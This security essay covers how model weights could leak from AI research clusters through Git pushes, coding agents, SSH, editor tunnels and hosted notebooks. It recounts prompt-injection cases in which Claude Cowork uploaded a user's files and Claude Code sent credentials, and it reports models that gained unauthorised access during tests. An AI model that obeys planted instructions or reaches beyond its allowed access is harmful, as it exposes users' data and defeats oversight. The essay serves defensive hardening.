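Suppose an organisation limits each session to 1 GB a day, blocks file transfer to laptops and reviews every export, but has an uncapped 1 Gbit/s connection to its code host. Malware acting through a researcher's session on a node with model weights can add a 140 GB checkpoint to a new repository and push it to the attacker's account on the same host. The session restrictions don't apply because the data never passes through the laptop, so the upload takes about 19 minutes instead of the 140 days it would take at 1 GB a day. If the host rejects files over 100 MB, the attacker can split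 the checkpoint into 1,400 pieces.

A list of approved destinations doesn't solve this problem. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an attack, reported by an outside party, on Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent for general office work. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that could connect to Anthropic's API, which the product needs to function. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. The model followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The filter allowed the upload because the destination was on its list.

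Anthropic now treats approving a domain as allowing every function available there. It fixed the flaw that allowed uploads with someone else's key by adding a proxy that passes only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token.

A similar proxy can control Git by allowing connections only to the organisation's repositories and only with tokens the organisation has issued. When Git runs over HTTPS, fetching and pushing use different URLs, so a proxy that decrypts the traffic can allow one and block the other. An internal Git server is simpler to reason about, because it brings in approved outside code and has no permission to push anything out. If everyday laptops can copy from that server, though, malware on them can still reach the code.

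Someone could copy model weights out of a cluster through Git or any other outside service that stores files. Hosted experiment trackers can usually store files as well as loss curves, and so can package registries and chat systems. An assessor should list every outside service that a node with weights can contact, then check whether someone could upload files from the node to their own account on that service.

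### AI coding agents and their credentials

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads files, edits code and runs commands to complete a task. It normally runs under the account of the person who started it and can use any credentials available to that account.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs on the user's machine with access to its files, command line and network. On an everyday laptop, those files may include cloud keys, Git tokens and the SSH key for the cluster. If the researcher has set up a shortcut to the cluster, an unrestricted agent can use it too, and its commands look the same on the cluster as the researcher's.

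An attacker can exploit this without installing malware. In an internal exercise in February 2026, one Anthropic employee sent another what looked like an ordinary request for help, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. One of the prompt's setup steps told the agent to read the cloud credentials file and send its contents to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and the agent sent the credentials 24 times. The model's safeguards are designed to detect actions that depart from what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the instructions. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would work, namely blocking the outgoing connection and keeping the credentials file out of reach.

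An agent on a development host typically inherits the researcher's credentials there, so it can submit jobs as the researcher, read the storage that the host mounts, and use any Git or service tokens stored on it. If the host has no access to model weights, the agent can reach them only through jobs. An agent in an interactive session on a node with access to the weights can read whatever the researcher can.

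Giving the agent a separate identity reduces the access it inherits from the user. In Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the computer's keychain, and the virtual machine gets a limited token for one session. Anthropic can revoke this token without affecting the user's credentials. On a development host, a similar token might let the agent push to one branch and submit jobs to a test queue, but not access checkpoints. The agent also needs its own system account or container, because a limited token does little good if the agent can open the file that holds the researcher's full-access token.

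Researchers may not realise which machine an agent runs on. When VS Code connects to a remote machine, many of its extensions run there, in a process called the extension host. An AI extension running on the cluster can read files there and send parts of them to an outside company's model.

Fred Hutch, a cancer research centre in Seattle, prohibits the use of GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code for VS Code on its cluster because of where the extension host runs. It also bans calls from the cluster to public AI services without a documented exception. Researchers may use offline models on the cluster, as well as AI services that the centre hosts and has reviewed. They may also run code that an AI tool wrote elsewhere, once they have reviewed it and disconnected it from the tool. For automated work, Fred Hutch wants the AI tool to write the workflow file and a person to submit it.

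A written rule depends on every researcher checking their extensions. Blocking outbound traffic enforces the rule because extensions then can't reach their providers. A company that trains its own models can run one inside the research zone as a replacement. An agent's requests to that model stay inside the zone, but the agent still needs limits on what it can change.

Asking the researcher to approve each action is a weak limit on an AI agent. Claude Code originally could read without asking but needed approval to write a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention as the requests accumulated. This suggests that users might approve a harmful request out of habit, although the 93% figure doesn't measure how many approvals were mistakes, since most requests were probably harmless.

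Anthropic then added a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the agent can write only to its working folder and has no network access by default. This cut permission requests by 84%. A separate automatic mode, which judges actions without asking the user, stops roughly 83% of the cases in which the agent exceeds its task. It is useful as a second layer, but it misses about 17% of these cases, which is too many to rely on it where model weights are stored.

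Agents also make it riskier to open downloaded code. Claude Code once read a project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the folder, so a downloaded repository could run an attacker's command as soon as someone opened it. Anthropic fixed the flaw by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading the settings. On a development host, the same kind of flaw would let an attack spread from one researcher's compromised repository to colleagues who open it.

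Stronger isolation also makes it harder for defenders to monitor agents. Companies that evaluated Cowork found that their security software couldn't inspect its virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. An organisation that isolates agents on development hosts should therefore collect logs from inside each container.

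### Changes at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models undergoing security tests had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems. OpenAI published an account of its defences on 18 August, and Anthropic published its own on 31 August.

OpenAI first paused all uses of frontier models in its research clusters where the model could run code or reach the internet through tools. It restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the workloads one by one. It now requires stronger sandboxes for model-written code and for software that a model's output could compromise. Its new network controls are meant to prevent a compromised workload or supporting service from opening a route to the internet or other internal networks. The company also removed potentially vulnerable shared services.

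The changes slowed research. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, on its latest models intended for deployment. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. Many workloads had yet to move to the new environments when OpenAI published its account. The company also expanded its monitoring of models that use tools, and this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models themselves.

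OpenAI went further in October, when its *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline environments for training and evaluating frontier models. The company had tested the boundaries of these environments with its strongest models. Its November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, makes sandboxing the main form of containment during research.

Anthropic did most of the work on its own infrastructure before the July disclosures. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the work began in early April, when the security team launched a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, and fewer people and automated accounts have standing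 access to systems with model weights or customer data. Internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate. Anthropic also sandboxes its most autonomous internal agents or checks their actions with automatic classifiers, and software reviews changes to infrastructure code before they take effect.

Both companies were largely responding to what their models might do, but several of the measures also protect against a compromised laptop. Blocking outbound traffic by default closes the direct Git route to researchers, agents and malware until someone approves an exception. Reducing standing access makes a hijacked session less likely to have permission to read weights at that moment. In their August statements, neither company explained where researchers' interactive sessions run, or whether anyone can still open one on a node that reads the weights.

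## Connecting by SSH, remote editors and outbound tunnels

SSH is a researcher's most direct route to a development host, and malware on the researcher's laptop can use the same route. Remote editors run over SSH, and the tunnels that VS Code opens through Microsoft's servers also use it underneath. The safety of a setup depends largely on settings that few researchers look at, such as how long a key works and whether machines in the research zone are allowed to open outbound connections.

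### A login through the gateway, step by step

An SSH certificate combines a public key with a statement signed by the organisation's certificate authority. The statement lists the accounts the key can open and specifies when it works. It can also allow or block features such as forwarding. At Isambard-AI, researchers have a separate Linux account for each project, and according to Alam and colleagues, the certificate lists all of a researcher's active accounts. Someone who steals the certificate and its private key can therefore open all of those projects, although each session has the permissions of only one.

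Once the laptop has a certificate, the connection works as follows:

1. The laptop connects to the access gateway and proves that it holds the private key by signing data unique to that connection. An eavesdropper can't reuse the signature.
2. The laptop asks the gateway to open a network connection to the development host. The SSH setting for this is ProxyJump.
3. Through that connection, the laptop logs in a second time, now to the development host itself. The laptop and the host encrypt everything between them, so the gateway passes on data it cannot read.
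4. The host checks the authority's signature, the expiry time and the list of accounts, then starts a shell.
5. The gateway and the host each log the session.

The gateway can log who connected, when, from which address and how much data passed, but not what the researcher typed, because step 3 encrypts it. An organisation that wants a record of commands can log them on the host, but an intruder with administrator rights may tamper with that log. It can also use a gateway that decrypts and re-encrypts each session, but anyone who takes over that gateway can read every researcher's work.

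Isambard-AI's bastions run from read-only images, and staff can patch one while the others carry the traffic. The university's central IT department runs programs on the bastions and login nodes that forward logs to NCC Group, an outside company that monitors them around the clock. An intruder who takes over a login node can stop new log entries but can't erase those already sent. People outside the Isambard team can also cut off a user's access.

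The laptop also has to check that it has reached the real host. On a first connection, SSH shows the host's fingerprint and asks the user to confirm it, but users can easily do so without comparing it to a trusted copy. VSC, an Austrian cluster, signs its host keys with its own certificate authority, so a laptop that trusts the authority can check them automatically.

### Agent forwarding and port forwarding

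An SSH agent is a program on the laptop that holds private keys in memory and signs login requests. Agent forwarding lets programs on the development host send these requests back to the laptop. A researcher might use forwarding to fetch code from a Git server without copying a key to the host.

SSH agent forwarding keeps the private keys on the laptop, but other people may still be able to use them. While the connection is open, an intruder with administrator rights on the host, or malware running there under the researcher's account, can use the agent to log in to any system its keys open. On a login node with many users, one intruder with administrator rights could reach other clusters and code repositories through everyone who has forwarding switched on. ProxyJump removes a common reason for forwarding, because the laptop itself logs in to the inner machine. Recent versions of OpenSSH,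 the most widely used SSH software, can also restrict a key to named destinations.

Disabling SSH agent forwarding may not be enough if the researcher uses VS Code, which has its own way of passing Git credentials. In *If You Run Long-Running Agents, Your VS Code Might Be Leaking Credentials*, Huang (2026) disabled agent forwarding and gave an AI agent on a remote host a limited GitHub token. VS Code still exposed the laptop's Git credentials on the host through a socket (a local connection point for programs) it had created there.

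Port forwarding makes a network port on one machine available on another. The most common form lets a researcher open a dashboard on the development host as if it were running on the laptop. Any other program on the laptop can open it too, and internal dashboards often have no password. Dynamic forwarding turns the host into a general proxy, through which malware on the laptop can probe every internal service that the host can reach. Reverse forwarding opens a port on the host that leads back to the laptop or its local network.

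NLR, a US national laboratory, prohibits tunnelling, graphical forwarding and file transfer through its SSH gateway and sends users who need them to a VPN. The ban reduces accidental exposure, but it would not stop a determined thief, who could print an encoded file to the terminal and save the text on a laptop. The ban also rules out VS Code's SSH extension, which needs forwarding enabled on the server, according to Microsoft's *Remote Development Tips and Tricks*. To keep the editor, an administrator can allow forwarding only to ports on the development host and use firewall rules to limit what that host can reach.

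### Short-lived keys at NERSC and Isambard-AI

NERSC, a US Department of Energy supercomputing centre that serves thousands of accounts, no longer lets users log in with SSH keys that never expire. It says its most common security incidents are account compromises through stolen credentials.

Its replacement, sshproxy, is a small program on the laptop. According to NERSC's *Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA)*, the researcher types a password followed by a six-digit code from a phone, and sshproxy saves a private key and a certificate that work for 24 hours. During that time, the researcher can connect as often as necessary without another code. CSC, Finland's national computing centre, also requires 24-hour certificates on its Roihu system, while Isambard-AI's last 12 hours. A key stolen at a random moment would work for another 12 hours on average at NERSC and six at Isambard-AI.

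NERSC's arrangement has three weak points:

- The private key is an ordinary file on the laptop, so malware can copy it. Isambard-AI signs a public key that the researcher supplies, and BriCS accepts any modern key type, which should include keys held in a hardware token.
- Researchers can log in through their home institution instead of using the password and code. If they have done so recently, the browser may not ask again, and malware with access to the browser could then request a fresh key unnoticed.
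- NERSC's sample configuration switches agent forwarding on. The forwarded agent may also hold keys for systems that have nothing to do with NERSC.

Automated workflows can't depend on someone typing a code every morning, so NERSC issues longer-lived keys for them after reviewing each request. These keys would be more useful to an attacker than ones that expire sooner. *What Deploying MFA Taught Us About Changing Infrastructure*, written by the staff who introduced the system, reports that the harder problems were largely social rather than technical.

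BriCS's *Log in (SSH and Clifton)* prohibits holding sessions open on login nodes with tmux and similar programs. These programs keep a terminal running after the user disconnects, and the rule is meant to stop some sessions from outliving their certificates. The centre may end sessions held open this way without warning, and its access terms explicitly forbid AI agents from bypassing the 12-hour limit. Researchers have to submit long work as jobs instead.

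Alam and colleagues acknowledge some limitations in the rest of Isambard-AI's design. Its many zones can confuse users. Its federated login covers research institutions, so government bodies and companies need accounts from a separate provider. Encryption is widespread in the login system but less common in the fast networks and file systems behind it. The administrators, a group of about 20, connect by a separate route that uses hardware security keys, their own private network and time-limited roles, and a researcher's stolen certificate does not give access to it.

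### What a remote editor installs on the host

VS Code's SSH extension makes a folder on the development host look like a local one. To do this, it needs a second program, VS Code Server, on the host. The steps below draw on Microsoft's *Remote Development using SSH*.

1. The editor logs in with the laptop's normal SSH software and sends a setup script to the host.
2. The script downloads VS Code Server. If the host has no internet access, the laptop downloads the server and sends it over SSH.
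3. The server starts, and the editor connects to it through a forwarded port inside the SSH connection.
4. When the researcher opens a file, the server sends its contents to the laptop. Saved changes travel back. Terminals and the debugger run on the host.
5. If a program on the host offers a web page, such as a plot viewer, the editor can forward its port to the laptop.

Extensions that change the editor's appearance run on the laptop, and most others run on the host. On a shared login node, other users may be able to connect to the port the server listens on, so Microsoft suggests a setting that replaces the port with a socket, which file permissions can protect.

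JetBrains Gateway works similarly. It installs a complete development program, the backend, on the host, and a thin client on the laptop displays the interface. Plugins can run on either side too.

Neither system requires users to store source code on the laptop, but nothing prevents them from doing so. Microsoft recommends two standard tools for using local programs on remote files, and one of them, rsync, copies whole folders to the laptop.

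*VSCode’s SSH Agent Is Bananas*, a 2025 post by the hosting company Fly.io, criticises how much VS Code installs on the remote host. Tramp, a remote-editing feature of the older editor Emacs, uses the shell commands already there. VS Code installs its own copy of Node, a program for running JavaScript, and a server that can browse the file system, edit any file the user can edit, start shells and keep itself running. The post alludes to the resemblance between such tools and remote access trojans. Fly.io would be "a little nervous" about using it on development servers and far more worried about using it in production.

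A researcher with an ordinary SSH shell can already do everything on that list, so the server adds little to what malware on the laptop could do. The critique is stronger when applied to the host, where researchers run frequently updated code from Microsoft and many extension publishers alongside their own work.

### What malware on the laptop gains

The table answers the four questions about a compromised laptop for these connections, assuming that the malware stays on the laptop and acts as the user.

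| Question | SSH or remote editor, key in a file | SSH or remote editor, key in hardware | Tunnel through a vendor's relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in from elsewhere? | Yes, until the certificate expires | No | Yes, with a stolen GitHub or Microsoft session |
| Use a live session? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copy in bulk? | Yes, up to any egress limit | Yes, up to any egress limit | Yes, unless the limit covers traffic to the relay |
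| Keep access after a wipe? | Through a planted key, job or startup file | Through a planted key, job or startup file | Through any of those, or a tunnel that restarts by itself |

A planted key is useless if the host accepts only certificates and ignores keys that users add to their own accounts. OpenSSH supports this configuration, which is one of the easiest improvements to make.

Malware can also use the editor to exploit the researcher's login. In VPN Central's *VS Code Remote-SSH Attack Path Lets Compromised Developer Machines Reach Cloud Servers*, security researcher Suman Kumar Chakraborty describes how malware can alter the setup script from step 1 before the editor sends it. The AI researcher logs in normally, with a second factor if the host requires one, and the host then runs the altered script. Microsoft closed the report because the behaviour matched the product's design.

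The technique adds little when the SSH key is stored in a file, because malware already running as the user could type into an open terminal instead. It matters more when a hardware key requires a touch for every login, because the malware can send its own commands over the connection that the researcher has just approved.

An editor extension can also compromise the laptop. In May 2026, a poisoned version of Nx Console, a popular VS Code extension, reached a GitHub employee's device, and the attacker gained access to about 3,800 internal repositories, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GitHub Breach Traced to Malicious 'Nx Console' VS Code Extension*. The attackers had first hacked an Nx developer's system following the TanStack attack, which also affected OpenAI (The Hacker News, 2026). A list of approved extensions would probably have included Nx Console, so holding back new versions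 for several days, as an internal package mirror can, is the more useful precaution.

### Attacks from the development host on the laptop

A remote editor also exposes the user's laptop to the host. *Visual Studio Code Remote*, Microsoft's listing for the extension, tells users to connect only to machines they trust, because a compromised one could run code on their computer.

The security firm Calif showed that this works in practice. During a test for a client, it broke into a server meant to be completely isolated, which a developer was using through Cursor, an AI-focused editor based on VS Code. According to Calif's *Vibe Hacking*, a malicious extension on the server could open a terminal on the developer's laptop and type commands into it. The method worked with the default settings of both editors and gave Calif a path to the client's internal network.

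This weakens the separation between development hosts and model weights. Suppose a researcher uses one laptop to connect to a development host without weights in the morning and a node with weights in the afternoon. Even though the host and the node have no network connection to each other, an attacker who takes over the host, perhaps through a poisoned package, can move to the laptop and wait for the afternoon session. An AI agent that runs untrusted code on the host creates the same risk, although many developers run agents on remote hosts to protect their laptops.

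Microsoft's position is that users decide what to trust. Visual Studio Magazine (2026) reported a similar answer to a different attack, in which a downloaded repository runs commands when someone opens it. Daniel Imms of the VS Code team replied that the users had granted trust to untrusted code, and pointed to Workspace Trust, the prompt where users choose whether to trust a folder, as the security model. That answer is reasonable for a folder from a stranger, but it helps less when someone has broken into a host that belongs to the researcher's employer, which the researcher had good reason to trust.

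Calif proposes that the editor ask for permission before a remote extension opens a local terminal or types into one. This would block the attack Calif demonstrated, but it expects that other attacks exist and that a full fix would take considerable work. Watching the editor's server folder on the host for changes offers limited protection, because an attacker who controls the host can interfere with the monitoring.

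An organisation can reduce the risk without waiting for Microsoft. It can run the editor's local client in a virtual machine that has no credentials for the more sensitive hosts. For hosts that run untrusted or model-written code, it can require a plain terminal without agent forwarding, or a browser-based editor.

### Outbound tunnels through a vendor's relay

SSH requires a path from the laptop to the host. Compute nodes usually have none, and an outbound tunnel avoids the problem by making both sides connect to a relay on the internet. Microsoft's *Developing with Remote Tunnels* describes the version in VS Code:

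1. The researcher runs one command on the remote machine, which installs VS Code Server and opens a connection to Microsoft's relay in its Azure cloud.
2. The researcher signs in on that machine with a GitHub or Microsoft account.
3. On the laptop, the researcher opens a link in a browser, or uses the desktop editor, and signs in with the same account.
4. The relay joins the two connections, and the editor sets up an encrypted SSH connection inside them.

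A typical firewall blocks incoming connections and allows outgoing web traffic. Both halves of the tunnel are outgoing connections, so the firewall needs no change and the remote machine opens no port to the network. The inner encryption prevents the relay from reading the editor's traffic. Web pages that users forward through the relay's own addresses have less protection because their encryption ends at Microsoft's servers, according to Microsoft's *Security*.

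Many computing centres recommend tunnels because researchers who connect their editor to a login node may run heavy programs there and slow it down for everyone. UF Research Computing, at the University of Florida, therefore directs all VS Code users to tunnels that run inside scheduled jobs. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, documents tunnels as a way to work on its Slurm compute nodes.

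Isambard-AI's documentation does the same, and this creates an exception to the access design. Under the BriCS procedure, the researcher needs an SSH certificate to submit the job, but the editor then connects through Microsoft's relay with a GitHub account. The traffic bypasses the bastion, so cutting off the user there would not close the tunnel. Someone who steals the researcher's GitHub session could access the compute node from any browser while the job runs.

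The example job lasts one hour, which limits how long its tunnel can stay open, but a tunnel on a login node has no such limit. The University of Exeter's *Getting set up before we start*, written for a 2026 workshop on the sister machine Isambard 3, tells participants to start a tunnel on a login node. If a participant left it running after disconnecting, it could outlast the 12-hour certificate.

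### How attackers have used tunnels

Attackers value the same features. *Operation Digital Eye* (Milenkoski and Martire) describes intrusions at large IT service providers in Southern Europe in June and July 2024. The security firms SentinelLabs and Tinexta Cyber attributed them to a group linked to China. The attackers got in through flaws in web and database servers, then installed VS Code on compromised machines and set it to open a tunnel whenever Windows started. They signed in with GitHub accounts and worked from a browser.

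The program had a valid Microsoft signature and its traffic went to Microsoft's cloud in Europe, so neither looked suspicious. The attackers also planted SSH keys as another way back in. The two firms stopped the intrusions before the attackers copied any data out.

In 2023, a security researcher identified a way to use VS Code tunnels in attacks. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found the Chinese group Stately Taurus using the technique against governments in Southeast Asia and believed this was its first use in a real attack. Darktrace later reported a campaign against South Korean targets in which a hidden command opened a VS Code tunnel.

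In these cases the attackers used the tunnel to keep or exploit access they already had. They did not rely on a flaw in Microsoft's relay. If a training cluster's firewall lets researchers reach the relay, an intruder on a compute node can also open a tunnel and sign in with an account the organisation has never seen.

### Blocking the relay or running one

Microsoft publishes the domain names that its relay uses, so an administrator can block them. Microsoft also offers finer-grained policies, but only for Windows devices, and training clusters generally run Linux. Blocking Microsoft's domains leaves other companies' relays open. If a research zone blocks all outbound traffic by default and allows only individual destinations, its administrator does not need a complete list of relays.

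Researchers still need to reach compute nodes with their editors. CMC-AAU's *Interactive VS Code session in a SLURM job*, a guide from Aalborg University in Denmark, shows how to connect VS Code over SSH to a job on a compute node. The session stays within the scheduler's limits on processor time and memory, and the connection still passes through the organisation's own gateway. For sites without outside tunnel services, the chip designer Arm describes running VS Code on the remote machine and opening it in a browser over SSH.

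An organisation can also run its own relay. Isambard-AI does this for web applications with a program called Zenith. A Zenith client running alongside the application opens an outgoing connection to a Zenith server that the Isambard team runs in a public cloud. A researcher who opens the application's address goes through the same kind of identity and project checks as for an SSH certificate. The application receives an expiring token, which it checks again before starting a session. The security team gets a log of each connection and can cut off any of them.

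The network technique is the same as Microsoft's, but access depends on the researcher's institutional login and current project membership instead of a GitHub account. Staff have to patch and monitor the relay, and anyone who takes it over sits between users and every application it serves. Isambard-AI also places Cloudflare's tunnel service in front of its Zenith server to absorb floods of hostile traffic, so connections still pass through an outside company.

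A research zone that holds valuable weights should probably block vendor relays and have editors connect to scheduled jobs over SSH. Running a private relay is worth the work if many researchers use browser-based tools. Allowing a vendor's relay makes sense mainly on clusters for open research, where easy access matters more and there is little secret to steal.

### Hardening checklist

MITRE's *Remote Access Tools*, an entry in a widely used public catalogue of attack techniques, lists signs of editor tunnels, including traffic to Microsoft's relay domains and editor programs started with tunnel options. The other signs below follow from how each control works. Some have innocent explanations, such as a laptop whose network address changes when its owner goes home.

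| Control | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|
| Accept only certificates that expire within a working day, and ignore keys that users add | A successful login without a certificate |
| Keep private keys in hardware and require a touch for each login | One certificate in use from two distant addresses |
| Disable agent forwarding on the server and check what the editor passes on | Logins to Git or other clusters that start from a development host without a matching request from the researcher |
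| Allow port forwarding only to the development host itself | Connections from that host to many internal addresses |
| Close sessions when their certificate expires | Sessions older than the certificate's lifetime |
| Hold back new versions of editor extensions | Unfamiliar extensions or changed files in the editor's server folder |
| Use separate laptop environments for untrusted hosts and hosts with weights | A terminal on the laptop that opens by itself during a remote session |
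| Block outbound traffic by default, including vendor relays | Requests for relay domains, or an editor program started with a tunnel option |
| Send gateway and host logs to a system that cluster administrators can't alter | A gap in one machine's logs, or unusual commands just after an editor connects |

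## Working through browser-based editors and hosted notebooks

A hosted notebook needs only a browser on the laptop. The researcher has no SSH key to lose, and the source code can stay in the research zone. But the login depends on a browser cookie, which malware can copy. A malicious document or web page may also be able to send commands through the researcher's session, even if the laptop has no malware.

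### From the browser to the kernel

Jupyter is the standard notebook software at research computing centres. Sites with many users often run JupyterHub, which gives each person a separate notebook server. The steps below draw on JupyterHub's *Technical Overview*.

1. The researcher opens the site in a browser. A proxy, the only component that accepts outside connections, passes the request to the hub.
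2. The hub checks who the researcher is, for example through the organisation's single sign-on.
3. The hub starts a personal notebook server for the researcher. On a cluster, this can run as a scheduled job on a compute node.
4. The hub tells the proxy to send that researcher's traffic to the new server, and the browser receives a cookie for it.
5. Before the personal server answers a request, it asks the hub whether the visitor is its owner.
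6. When the researcher runs a cell (a block of code in the notebook), the browser sends the code to the personal server, which passes it to a kernel. The kernel is a separate process that runs the code and returns the output.

The browser and the server exchange code and output over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so either side can send data at any time.

A kernel runs whatever code it receives, with the permissions of the researcher's account. One line of Python can start a shell command, read a checkpoint or open a network connection. Turning off Jupyter's built-in terminal doesn't remove shell access, because a notebook cell can run the same commands.

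Thomas, Kandes and colleagues (2025), in *The SDSC Satellite Reverse Proxy Service for Launching Secure Jupyter Notebooks*, call a notebook "a backdoor into the user's account". At the San Diego Supercomputer Center, they found that researchers started notebooks with the default settings, which sent everything unencrypted, and tended to run them on login nodes. The centre encouraged them to use SSH tunnels or certificates, but when this meant extra manual work, people kept using the easier, insecure method. The centre ruled out running JupyterHub on its login nodes because the hub would have had administrator rights on machines with thousands of user accounts.

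The centre's own proxy, Satellite, has been in use since autumn 2020 and makes the safer method easier to use than the less safe one. The researcher runs one script, which gets a unique web address and submits a job. When the job starts, Satellite connects the address to the notebook on the compute node. It removes the connection after a set time, which can't exceed the cluster's limit on job length. The compute node needs no public address, and only machines inside the cluster can request a link from Satellite. Traffic between Satellite and the notebook is still unencrypted, so an intruder on the internal network could read it.

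### Cloud workspaces and who runs them

A browser-based editor works much like a hosted notebook but provides a full code editor. The open-source program code-server, for example, runs VS Code on a remote machine and displays it in a browser. GitHub Codespaces, Google Cloud Workstations and Coder add a control service that creates a machine or container for each user, installs the project's tools and can shut down idle workspaces. Many of these products also let an editor on the laptop connect over SSH, which brings back the risks of a remote editor.

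The products differ in who runs the control service. An organisation can run Coder or JupyterHub entirely on its own servers, including inside the research zone. GitHub runs both the control service and the machines for Codespaces. Google runs the control service for Google Cloud Workstations, but the machines sit in the customer's private cloud network.

A vendor can fix a flaw for all its customers at once, but all of them may be exposed until it does. The vendor's login page is also normally open to the whole internet, and one account may give access to several services. In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron broke into OpenAI's user forum through an image-processing flaw, then used a weakness in OpenAI's single sign-on to take over employees' accounts for ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding agent. As rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob describe in *Hacking OpenAI*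 (2026), an employee's Codex account let them open a proposed code change in an internal repository. They did this without compromising anyone's laptop. OpenAI fixed its side about 14 hours after their first report.

Google's *Securing Infrastructure for AI Applications*, a training exercise, shows how to lock down a notebook that Google hosts. The notebook's machine has no public address, accepts one named user through Google's proxy and denies that user administrator rights. The notebook runs under its own service account, which can start AI jobs and save files to storage but can't read stored files, so an attacker in the notebook can't directly open checkpoints already there. But jobs started from the notebook may have wider permissions, and researchers who need to load data would also need wider permissions. The exercise also lets the machine open connections to the internet, which should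 not be allowed for a notebook that can read valuable weights.

### What malware on the laptop gains

The answers to the four questions depend heavily on whether the notebook is behind the access gateway or reachable from any browser. The table assumes malware that stays on the laptop and acts as the user.

| Question | Self-hosted notebook behind the gateway | Vendor-run workspace open to the internet |
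|---|---|---|
| Log in from elsewhere? | Only if the attacker can also get through the gateway | Yes, with a stolen cookie, until it expires |
| Use a live session? | Yes | Yes |
| Copy in bulk? | Yes, through downloads and cell outputs, up to any egress limit | Yes, and often through a connected code host |
| Keep access after a wipe? | Through a planted token, extension or startup file, or a kernel that is still running | Through any of those, or an SSH key added to the account |

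On the vendor-run workspace, an infostealer may need to run only once to steal a session cookie that lets the attacker run code as the researcher from another browser. Device-bound sessions would make the cookie expire within minutes on another machine, but only if the workspace's operator supports them. Requiring users to pass the gateway's own device check before they can reach the notebook has a similar effect and works with any browser.

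Malware that stays on the laptop can use the cookie to send the same requests as the notebook page, including requests to run code. It doesn't need to control the browser window, so the researcher may see nothing unusual on the screen.

A browser protects the laptop from the development host better than a remote editor does. A malicious program on the host can display a misleading page, but it can't open a terminal on the laptop unless it also exploits a flaw in the browser.

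An organisation can also rebuild every workspace from a clean image overnight, without waiting for signs of a compromise. Researchers usually want to keep their home directories, but an attacker can leave a startup file or a malicious notebook extension there. To get the full benefit, the organisation has to rebuild the home directory as well, which means keeping code in a repository and storing data separately.

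### Malicious notebooks and cross-site scripting

In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a script to run inside a page that the browser trusts. On a notebook site, that script can do anything the researcher's page can do, including run code in a kernel.

In April 2026, the Jupyter project disclosed a flaw of this kind. An attacker could add a fake button to a notebook file and make it look like one of Jupyter's own. A researcher who opened the file and clicked the button gave away a login token. The attacker could then read and change files, run code and open terminals, according to GCVE's *Jupyter Notebook Vulnerable to Authentication Token Theft via CommandLinker XSS* (2026). Jupyter fixed the flaw in Notebook 7.5.6 and JupyterLab 4.5.7. Sites that couldn't update immediately could disable the affected help extensions, according to Rapid7.

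Jupyter fixed at least two related flaws the same year. Before version 2.20, Jupyter Server displayed notebooks converted to web pages without isolating them from the rest of the site, according to Averlon's *CVE-2026-44727*. In August, Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-73415* (2026) recorded a flaw in JupyterLab's image viewer that could let an attacker run code on the server if a researcher opened a crafted image and then moved it to a new browser tab.

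A malicious script can give commands from inside the researcher's browser, so blocking outside access to the notebook server doesn't stop it, although it does leave a stolen token of little use. The more dependable protections are to update quickly and to limit what the kernel can read and where it can connect. Researchers often exchange notebooks, so they should open unfamiliar ones in a workspace without access to weights.

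### Missing checks on WebSockets

Browsers normally prevent one website from reading another's responses, but this rule doesn't cover WebSockets. The server has to check the Origin header, in which the browser names the site that opened the connection. Gitpod, a popular cloud workspace service, didn't do this in early 2023. Ward (2023), in *Gitpod remote code execution 0-day vulnerability via WebSockets*, describes how the security firm Snyk used the omission:

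1. The attacker creates a workspace on Gitpod and alters its copy of VS Code to serve a malicious page.
2. Another Gitpod user, already logged in, opens a link to that page.
3. The page opens a WebSocket to Gitpod's main server, and the browser attaches the user's cookie. Modern browsers often withhold cookies from requests that come from another site, but they count all subdomains of gitpod.io as the same site.
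4. The server accepts the cookie and carries out the page's commands. These retrieve the user's access tokens and add the attacker's SSH key to the account.

The attacker then had full access to the user's workspaces and control of their account on the code-hosting service. To prevent this, the server has to reject connections from unexpected origins. Gitpod updated its hosted service the day after Snyk's report. Customers who ran their own copy had to wait 16 days for a corrected version and then install it themselves.

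A simpler flaw, reported in 2026, affected marimo, a newer notebook program. Its terminal accepted WebSocket connections without a login, so anyone who could reach the server could open a shell. The security firm Sysdig watched an attacker use the flaw on a server that was apparently a decoy, since it contained a trap for AI agents. *Human Attacker Hits Machine-Speed Exploitation of Marimo RCE* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the attacker took cloud credentials from the notebook's machine, used them to fetch an SSH key from Amazon's secrets store and logged in to a bastion. This took eight seconds, after about four hours of writing and debugging scripts.

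Updating to marimo 0.23.0 fixes the vulnerability. Sysdig also advised limiting the notebook's cloud permissions so that it can't read a bastion's key. That advice applies to any notebook, because an attacker who finds gateway credentials there can use them without access to the researcher's laptop.

### Users who share a domain

By default, JupyterHub puts the hub and all the personal servers on one domain, so browsers treat them as a single website and drop many of the protections that normally keep sites apart. JupyterHub's *Security Overview* says the software is designed for modest groups of "semi-trusted" users. If one user can get another to open a malicious page, that page may be able to act on the second user's server.

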